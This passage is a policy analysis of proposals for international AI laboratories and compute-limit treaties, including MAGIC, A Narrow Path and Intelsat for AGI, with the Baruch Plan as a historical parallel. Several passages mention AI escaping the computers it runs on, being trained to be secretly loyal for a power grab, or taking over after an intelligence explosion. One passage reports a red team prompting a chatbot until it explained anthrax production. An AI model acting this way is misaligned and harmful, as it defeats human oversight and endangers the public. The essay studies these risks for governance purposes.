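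EFAI follows CERN less closely in funding. CERN's money comes mainly from steady payments by its member states, while private partners will provide most of EFAI's first billion under a five-year commitment. Science|Business's objection to the Commission's earlier AI plans therefore applies to EFAI too.

The companies may have good reasons to pay. AMD, for example, competes with Nvidia and would benefit if a respected laboratory wrote software for AMD's chips. The companies could influence the research without controlling it, because a director who hopes for another €800 million will listen to the people who gave the first. The member states could reduce that risk by agreeing early on how much they will pay after 2031.

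EFAI resembles CERN most in its open science, but this may be difficult to maintain. The Centre for Future Generations expected the Franco-German laboratory to do "security-sensitive and dual-use work" (dual-use research has both civilian and military uses) in-house and to protect it from spies. EFAI can't do that work and also publish everything. It could leave the sensitive projects to national agencies, as CERN leaves weapons research to its members, or add a closed section and give up some of its openness.

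EFAI also seems likely to differ from CERN in staffing. Its money is for a dedicated laboratory with its own researchers, whereas most physicists at CERN are employed by other institutions. EFAI could still use CERN's method for part of its work by giving ELLIS researchers computing time and a desk while their universities kept paying them. IDEAS would be a natural place to try this because it hosts the ELLIS unit in Warsaw and belongs to ELAI, and its director sits on EFAI's advisory committee.

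## How would an institute with a monopoly on advanced AI work?

An institute with a monopoly on advanced AI would train the largest models itself, while governments stopped everyone else from doing so. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) explain how this could work, but they don't discuss whether governments would agree to it or which laws it would need.

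Hausenloy and colleagues want experts to watch every large training run and be ready to stop it, which they think only a single, tightly controlled institution could do. They think it would be too late for governments to test models after companies have trained them, because a model may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training.

### How the ban would work

The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would first ban large training runs at home. These bans would become the basis for a treaty that set up MAGIC. The United States and China could lead the effort, but the founders would have to promise early on that every other country could join.

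MAGIC would then build one of the most secure facilities in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting it in a country like Singapore, which is stable, has technical expertise and is on good terms with both the United States and China. The most sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to guard.

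Member states would require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to refuse any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That is a little optimistic, because if a start-up books 2,000 chips for a month, the cloud company can work out how much computing that allows but can't tell from the booking whether the start-up will train one large model or fifty small ones. The rule also needs to cover companies like Google, Meta and xAI, which train models in their own data centres.

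To keep the ban working for years, members would have to control the chips as well. In 2023 most companies could buy Nvidia's H100 chips, and nobody tracked where they went. MAGIC's members would keep a directory of such chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. *Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's summary of the report by Sastry and colleagues, mentions two further options. Manufacturers could limit how many other chips each chip can connect to, or several parties could share a "start switch", so that a training run could begin only if all of them agreed.

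Members would also check on each other. Data centres might have to report large training runs to an international auditor, and inspectors might visit to examine the hardware. Hausenloy and colleagues say little about how inspections would work, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has since proposed detailed rules for a separate treaty. Under the rules in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), anyone planning a training run above a monitored threshold must report the code, data and expected FLOP to a joint technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. The body's staff can read sensitive data there without taking copies away, and can pause the run if they find something alarming.

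MIRI's proposed treaty aims to halt dangerous AI development without a central laboratory. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and limit the size of training runs. Governments could therefore adopt most of MAGIC's ban without creating MAGIC. Either way, they would need inspectors who can read training code, and MAGIC would want to hire the same people.

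### What MAGIC would build and share

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and keep within limits. If it could prove that such a model was safe, it would slowly build more capable ones; otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for these safer designs. They also expect safer models to be less useful at first. This is one reason they want a ban, since customers in open competition would choose the more capable and less safe product.

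Countries would want something in return for giving up the right to train large models. MAGIC's first products would be narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. MAGIC could share each discovery with every member at almost no extra cost once it had checked that the discovery was safe. Later, if MAGIC built general-purpose AI that people could control, members would also divide the profits.

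Income from automating a large part of the economy is harder to share than a cure for a disease, and Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for dividing it. They say that many countries could join the ban while only a few joined the most sensitive research. A small country might therefore receive medicines and money without seeing how MAGIC's models work.

### The two thresholds

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest sorting training runs by the total compute they use. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", the country where the run takes place would monitor it closely, and the developer would have to submit reports and undergo regular audits. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", the run would be illegal by default for anyone except MAGIC. They suggest that cloud companies refuse runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, and give no figure for the lower threshold.

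Suppose a company has 1,000 AI chips, each of which delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what engineers typically get from an H100. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they reach the limit in about a month:

*10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days*

That is roughly 694,000 chip-hours. At €2 an hour, a common price for an H100 in 2025, the run would cost about €1.4 million, which many start-ups and universities could afford. EFAI could reach the limit with two and a half days of its planned computing time, and a gigafactory with 100,000 such chips could do it in seven hours. A ban at this level would therefore apply to far more than a few giant companies.

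MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was already strict in 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 20 times the limit, and that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 500 times. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The number above 10²⁴ must be considerably larger, and it has grown since.

Some of these models are ones that anyone can download. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models in April 2024. Researchers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The larger of the first two Llama 3 models has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

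*6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

MAGIC's ban applies to training, so people could presumably keep using copies of models they already have. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is stricter. It would also forbid possessing or using AI systems above its "Moratorium Threshold", for military as well as civilian purposes. If the threshold were set at 10²⁴ FLOP, governments enforcing the treaty would have to find and delete copies of Llama 3 on private computers all over the world.

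Hausenloy and colleagues say that work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before. Most need far less compute than the limit allows. CERN's planned physics model should also be legal if it is about as complex as GPT-3, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. But a compute limit would apply equally to a huge biology model and a huge chatbot, so the treaty would need exceptions. MIRI's technical body could grant them for specialised medical or safety research.

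Other plans and laws draw the line in very different places. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare many of them:

| Plan or law | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | Regulation begins |
| Tolga Bilge's treaty, first limit | 10²³ | Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may develop models |
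| MAGIC | 10²⁴ | Only MAGIC may develop models |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law treats the model as a "systemic risk" |
| Tolga Bilge's treaty, second limit | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Nobody may develop models |
| President Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the government |

Bilge's second limit would apply even to his own joint laboratory, which could train a model of about GPT-4's size but not a much larger one. MAGIC could train models of any size, as long as it could prove that each new one was safe.

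### Why the limit would have to fall

Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, so a fixed compute limit would allow more capable models every year. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time to compensate.

The limit might have to fall quickly. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a 2026 forum essay, cites estimates that better training methods make compute about three times as effective each year. At that rate, compute would become 27 times as effective in three years. A developer in 2026 could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model about as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 took. To keep the ban as strict as at first, MAGIC's members would have had to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The 1,000 chips in the example would reach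 that in 26 hours.

The essay also cites a threefold gain each year from improvements that developers make after the main training run. Together, the two gains make compute roughly ten times as effective each year, or a thousand times over three years. The limit would then have to be 10²¹ FLOP, which a single chip could reach in 29 days. Inspectors can find a cluster of 1,000 chips by its size and power consumption, but they would have little hope of finding one chip in an office.

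These rates are rough and may not continue, but they explain why proposals call for frequent revisions. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. At a tenfold annual gain, the limit would be ten times too loose after a year. Scholefield and colleagues also cite two researchers who favour a review every couple of months, which would be unusually fast for a treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that if powerful models become small and cheap enough, a compute limit may stop working altogether.

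A limit on training compute also doesn't cover the compute used to run a model. Developers can get better answers from an existing model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once. Neither adds to the training total, and people can do both on computers in many places.

### Working at MAGIC

MAGIC would choose scientists for their expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and try to recruit from many countries. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to the monitoring of scientists at nuclear facilities, which they say covers finances, psychological fitness and personal relationships. Each researcher would know only part of the work. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison, and a non-compete clause would stop former staff from working on similar AI projects.

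The Dutch physicist who spent a year at CERN could publish her results and teach her students what she had learned. After a year at MAGIC, she could tell them almost nothing about her work, and she might not be allowed to continue the research. Her university would have little reason to lend her, so MAGIC would probably have to hire most of its scientists outright.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how long the non-compete clause would last or what counts as a similar project. Because large training runs would be illegal everywhere else, the clause would mainly affect people who wanted to work on smaller models. If MAGIC interpreted the clause broadly, it could also keep former staff from testing models for a government, even though the institute is devoted to safety.

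MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries, because safety research can make AI more powerful. Suppose its staff learned to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model, which would be easier to understand and control. If the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable. The leak would also let outsiders do more with the compute they were still allowed to use, so members would have to lower the limit again.

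Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big project can keep secrets. Most of the public knew nothing about it, but Soviet spies passed on details of the bomb's design. Although MAGIC would have far fewer people to watch, some of its secrets would fit on a portable drive.

The proposal also includes a less closed version of MAGIC, which would run a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely under its monitoring. Safety researchers elsewhere could continue to study how models work or how to prove that a model will stay within limits. This would keep universities involved in the field, but only MAGIC's own staff could test ideas on the most advanced models.

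### Hogarth's island

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, described a similar institution a few months earlier in the *Financial Times* (2023). He imagined an "Island" where experts would try to build "God-like AI", his name for a superintelligent computer that learns on its own and can transform the world. The island would be a highly secure site without an internet connection. All other attempts to build such AI would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only once the AI was provably safe. Soon afterwards, Hogarth became the first head of the UK government taskforce that grew into the AI Safety Institute.

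Hogarth wanted governments to regulate God-like AI the way they regulate experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and narrower AI the way they regulate new medicines, which companies may develop but must test in trials. He called the island a thought experiment and gave no compute limit. Someone would therefore have to decide whether a company was trying to build God-like AI or a better chatbot, and companies would say they were building a chatbot. MAGIC's compute limit is cruder, but an inspector can check it by counting chips and the hours they run.

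### A Narrow Path

Miotti returned to the idea in 2024 with three co-authors, including Bilge. Their plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at most tasks) for 20 years. Countries would first pass their own restrictions, then set up international institutions to make those restrictions last, and finally develop a science of intelligence that could predict a model's abilities before anyone trains it.

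The plan divides MAGIC's responsibilities between two bodies, which Miotti describes in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. An International AI Safety Commission would monitor compute and check that countries followed the rules. A separate laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do more advanced research than private companies were allowed to do. It would share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe, and could give the riskier ones to governments only. Because the two bodies would be separate, the inspectors would not work for the laboratory that benefits from the ban.

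*A Narrow Path* also relies less on a single compute limit. It would ban AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the computers it runs on, and AI whose abilities its developers can't bound in advance. Developers would need a licence for other powerful models. Regulators would compare these models with remote office workers and treat any that performed better as having crossed the compute limit, even if the developer had used little compute. This would catch some of the algorithmic advances that MAGIC's limit misses.

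The first of these bans could be very broad, because the plan applies it to AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write line by line. A reader pointed out in a comment on the published summary that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. A company might therefore break the law by using a chatbot to help design its next model.

The plan would also limit the total computing power of each data centre, so that a government that broke the treaty would need a long time to train a forbidden model. Nuclear weapons experts call this the breakout time. A site limited to 100 of the chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors could visit several times during training. Miotti has a much higher limit in mind. A government could cheat by combining several data centres, though he expects the slow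 connections between them to make training inefficient.

### Brundage's pooled project

Brundage proposes a pooled project that would let outsiders compete, at least at first. Participants would begin by designing chips and data centres that even the most capable spies could not steal models from. They would then work together on safety and agree on how to increase their models' abilities. They would pool their computing power and technical secrets only after these steps, and use them to build AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute its benefits, mostly by giving people online access or weaker copies.

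The plans treat outside developers differently:

| Plan | Does it ban outside work? | What could others still do? |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes, above a compute limit | Train smaller models and study safety |
| Hogarth's island | Yes, for any attempt to build "God-like AI" | Develop narrower AI under strict rules |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes, for superintelligence and other dangerous kinds of AI | Develop less powerful AI, in some cases with a licence |
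| Brundage's project | Not at first, though members might ban rivals later | Train any model until a ban exists |

Brundage would leave most smaller models and companies alone. He expects the project to get so far ahead that it could slow down for safety without a rival catching up. But companies would keep improving their models during the first two steps of his plan, and he expects progress to speed up in the third, whereas MAGIC would begin by stopping that progress.

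Brundage also wants less secrecy than MAGIC would impose. The weights would have to stay secret, but the public should know who can change a model's behaviour, and staff should be able to expose false statements by their leaders. He would test a system in which each team knew only some of the technical secrets, and would drop it if it made outsiders too suspicious. Members would share control even if all the computers were in one place. He suggests having randomly chosen members of the public make some decisions, so that no company or country could use its vote to delay the project while it caught up.

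The project could start small. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Companies could also sign contracts that took effect only when enough others had joined. No company would have to take a large risk at any step. But as long as the shares stayed this small, the companies would keep nearly all their computing power for their own models, and the project would have no lead over them.

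## Would a monopoly make AI safer, and could states agree to it?

The case for a monopoly institute rests on three premises:

1. Developers who race one another neglect safety.
2. A developer without rivals could slow down whenever it needed to.
3. One site is easier to guard and inspect than many.

Racing probably makes developers less careful. But a monopoly would end the race only if it included every country that can build frontier AI, above all the United States and China. By December 2026, neither had offered to join one. A monopoly that left China out might make the race worse. Any monopoly would also give one organisation enormous power.

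### Does racing make developers careless?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers of an American race with China to build AGI. The United States might lose. The race might also cause a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side could fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Worst of all, people might lose control of a superintelligent AI, and then neither country would win.

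They think a race makes that loss of control more likely because unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI. A race takes time and researchers away from safety, and secrecy makes it harder for rivals to work on safety together. Even a responsible developer may cut corners if it expects whoever finishes first to gain a lasting advantage. Developers may also honestly disagree about what is safe. If four think a training method is too dangerous and a fifth thinks it is fine, the fifth will use it.

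This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much competition reduces safety work. Competition can also improve safety. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the Oxford research group Forethought points out that companies have reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems, and to publish safety research so that they look more responsible than their competitors. OpenAI announced its agreements with outside evaluators a month after Anthropic did, which may be an example. Governments can also regulate competing companies, so a monopoly has to be better than well-regulated competition, not just better than unregulated competition.

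### Would a sole developer slow down?

Brundage wants his pooled project to have a lead so large that even a rival that ignored safety completely could not overtake it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a similar case. It suggests that a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable during an "intelligence explosion", when AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further.

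Merging the Western companies would probably not create such a lead. The merged project would have more compute than any one company has now, but it would probably be more bureaucratic and have fewer competing ideas. China might merge its own companies, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, where a large share of the world's advanced chips are made. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to defend a pause. In 2024 Forethought guessed that the race between the two countries would probably intensify.

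MAGIC would avoid this problem if China joined at the start. Its members would still have to worry about secret projects, because a country that cheated would gain more once its rivals had stopped competing. MAGIC relies on chip controls and inspections to prevent this, and Brundage relies on his project's lead. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms are likely to make limits on computing ineffective in the long run. A monopoly could therefore give researchers more time to work on safety, but it probably wouldn't provide permanent protection.

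Staying far ahead may also speed up the technology that the monopoly is supposed to slow down. Forethought's proposed project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This might be very expensive, since on current trends the largest single run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Forethought admits that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this because the project could then choose when to stop and start. That reasoning holds only if the project does stop when it should. MAGIC's plan to begin with models like GPT-4 and expand slowly is safer in this respect, though its ban would be much harder to negotiate.

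### Is one project easier to protect?

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and a government could give it the best protection available. Inspection would also be simpler, because if only one organisation could legally train large models, an inspector would know immediately that anyone else doing so was breaking the law.

But a single project would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with more effort. If it grew larger than all the companies it replaced combined, it would also have more employees and buildings to protect. Forethought's 2024 analysis concludes that a merger would probably stop less capable attackers from stealing models, but might not stop China. It also finds no reason the American government couldn't require strong security at several companies.

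Critics call a monopoly a single point of failure, because a mistake or a theft there would affect the best model in the world and nobody else would have an equally good one. The reply is that several developers can mean several points of failure. Suppose that each of five companies has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

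*1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%*

A monopoly would then be safer if its risk was below 9.6%. These numbers are only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the companies cannot protect anyone from each other's mistakes. If they often caught one another's errors, or if their models could help defend against a rogue one, five companies might be safer than one.

A monopoly might also choose the wrong approach to safety and have nobody to correct it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many research groups with different methods would probably make faster progress than a centralised one. Brundage replies that today's competition wastes talent, because the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one company. He proposes that former competitors test each other's models and that scientists around the world be allowed to study the most advanced ones, on site or through special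 interfaces. A monopoly could support more varied safety research than the companies do if it worked this way, but would support less if it kept its models to itself.

### Who would control the monopoly?

Forethought's main objection in 2024 was the concentration of power. If only one Western organisation had the most advanced AI, no competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without rivals to keep up with, it would not need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A small group might train the AI to be secretly loyal to them and use it to seize power.

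Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes this worry further, arguing that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from building a similar system. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one. Forethought argues that this possibility makes control by several democracies more desirable, because the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was lower but still substantial, at 31%, in the countries most likely to join the project.

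"Intelsat for AGI", a plan that Forethought published in January 2026, is designed to include such checks. It is named after the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and about twice the estimated compute used to train Grok 4, so it would affect only a handful of developers.

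Votes would depend on shares in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the basic rules for its behaviour, would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The vote might protect the other members less than it seems to, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only shares with voting rights counted, the American share of the vote would be:

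*52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) ≈ 67.5%*

This is just over two-thirds, so only the second condition would restrain the United States. It would need the support of five other founders.

The plan also includes physical checks. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are more convincing than a voting rule, because a government can ignore a vote more easily than it can decrypt a file. They partly answer Forethought's own question from 2024 about what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks. However, a coalition that included most of the chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to resist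 than the United States alone.

Forethought's 2024 and 2026 conclusions are based on different comparisons, although they seem to conflict. In 2024 it asked whether the West should have one project or several, and called the effects of centralising very unclear, with a best guess of "probably net bad". In 2026 it compared an international project with an American government project, regulated companies and a project led by the United Nations. It tentatively called the international project the most desirable feasible way to govern the change to superintelligence, but was still worried about bureaucracy and the abuse of power. According to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of this research is unfinished work that Forethought does not plan to continue.

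A narrower monopoly might keep some of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, Forethought suggests reserving only the most dangerous work for the international project, especially building large models that can automate AI research. Companies could still train large models for cancer screening or forecasting, with supervisors from the project on site if necessary. This would give companies less reason to oppose the plan and other countries less reason to race. However, someone might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. Coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, so the ban would also have to separate ordinary programming tools from tools that help build better AI.

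### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed a monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In June 1946, ten months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. The plan proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, control supplies of uranium and thorium, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use research reactors and make radioactive tracers for medicine, under licence.

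Baruch made the same argument about inspection that supporters of an AI monopoly make now. If only the Authority could do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would give "an unambiguous danger signal". He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because its staff would otherwise fail to recognise misuse.

The Baruch Plan required swift punishment for violations and barred the five great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to protect violators. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an earlier American report that Baruch drew on had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. The timing in Baruch's plan also favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

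The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram the Soviet counterproposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents suggesting that Stalin was trying to look reasonable, whether or not he wanted an agreement. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all inspection. Stalin soon approved a proposal for inspectors, but they would work within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. That December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by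 ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect. Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

American support was weak too. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan by mid-1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected different things from an agreement, so a compromise on the veto probably would not have saved the plan.

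Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology, and most of them make a monopoly harder:

- States controlled early nuclear technology, while companies develop most AI and already make money from it.
- Nuclear tests and supply chains are easier to monitor than AI development.
- A country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.
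- Everyone had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, while the worst risks of AI are still predictions.

They thought in 2021 that the great powers were better placed to agree on AI because they knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less incompatible economic systems. They also warn against drawing too much from a single case. Still, the quarrel over timing could easily happen again. If American companies were ahead, China would want them to stop before it opened its data centres to inspectors, and the United States would want the inspections first.

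The Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers and left countries to run their own nuclear industries. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. For AI, this would mean an inspection agency without a central laboratory.

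### Could states agree in December 2026?

The American government still treats AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite his administration's aim of "global AI dominance". Its policy has been inconsistent, since it also allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. But in November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

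Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. In their view, the story of a race comes mainly from the United States, and China may feel forced to compete if Americans keep telling it. This is a good reason to avoid provoking China, but the evidence comes mostly from what Chinese leaders say and do in public, which might look the same if China had a secret programme. Even if China is not racing, it might not accept a monopoly in which the United States had most of the votes.

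Forethought left China out of its list of founders because it assumed the United States would refuse to include it. It also left out Taiwan as a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. If it refused to share control, its allies could threaten to withhold equipment, such as the Dutch machines that chipmakers need to print the smallest circuits. Forethought accepts that such threats are far from likely today, but thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed superintelligence was close.

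Some company leaders already want to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training runs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

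The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September, goes much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain warning signs, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes strong AI laws more likely, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) notes that such laws would still need Trump's signature.

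In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international AI agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

None of these current political proposals would create a multinational institute:

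| Proposal | What it would create | A multinational institute? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | American rules for frontier developers | No |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | An American ban and a federal department | No |
| Casar's narrower ban | An American ban on AI that builds better AI | No |
| Manchester Compact | An international agreement on control and checks | No |
| MAGIC | A worldwide ban and one permitted developer | Yes |
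| Intelsat for AGI | A US-led developer and limits on its members | Yes |

The American bill could still help MAGIC, whose supporters want national bans to come first, but it would serve equally well as the basis for a treaty without a laboratory. The Manchester Compact is easier to accept because countries would not have to give up their own frontier AI, but its independent checks would need people who know how to test advanced models.

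Rendall and colleagues expect plans for an AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan. They think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because no country wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to AI safety problems in the same way, and bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as a first step. A shared institute could do the safety research while each country kept its own AI companies.

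## How scarce are the experts that AI governance needs?

The inspections and independent checks that governments are discussing depend on people who can test an advanced AI model themselves. The main public bodies doing this work in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States probably have about 200 such people between them. Lawyers and administrators seem much easier to find. Nobody has counted the people who track chips or could verify a treaty.

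### Which tasks need researchers?

Governance work covers several jobs, and a research institute would want to hire only some of the people who do them:

| Task | Who does it | Would a research institute want them? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for governments | Machine learning engineers, security and biology specialists | Nearly all |
| Writing technical standards | Measurement scientists, engineers, experienced negotiators | Some |
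| Enforcing the law | Lawyers, investigators, case managers, technical specialists | Mainly the technical specialists |
| Tracking chips | Export-control and customs officers, supply-chain analysts, chip engineers | Mainly the engineers |
| Verifying treaties | Inspectors who can read training code, data centre and security engineers | Most |
| Advising negotiators | Diplomats, lawyers, a few technical advisers | Only the technical advisers |

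The overlap is greatest in model testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) has a "red team" that attacks the safeguards of new models. For The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reporter watched four of the institute's experts send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. The team's advertisement for researchers, AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, asked for hands-on research experience with large language models and papers at leading conferences. A laboratory like EFAI would probably ask for the same.

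Enforcing AI law takes a wider mix of people. Only the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while national authorities check most other AI systems once they are on the market. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications from technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists could come from any of ten fields, including model evaluation, interpretability, the security of model weights, and AI chips. The lawyers needed two or three years' experience in EU digital law, competition law or product safety law. A lawyer who had investigated cartels or unsafe toys could therefore apply, as long as they also knew the legal problems that AI raises.

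The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated what each part of this work would cost at the US government's testing centre. It assumes that one employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. If its estimates for each task cover only staff, they imply these numbers of people:

| Work at a fully funded US centre | Annual cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
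| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, negotiating international standards, working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Bringing frontier expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |

About three-quarters of these people would design tests and standards or run the tests. The think tank thinks the centre could employ more of them at first and move some to other work later, because many tests need no major update for years.

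### How many people do this work now?

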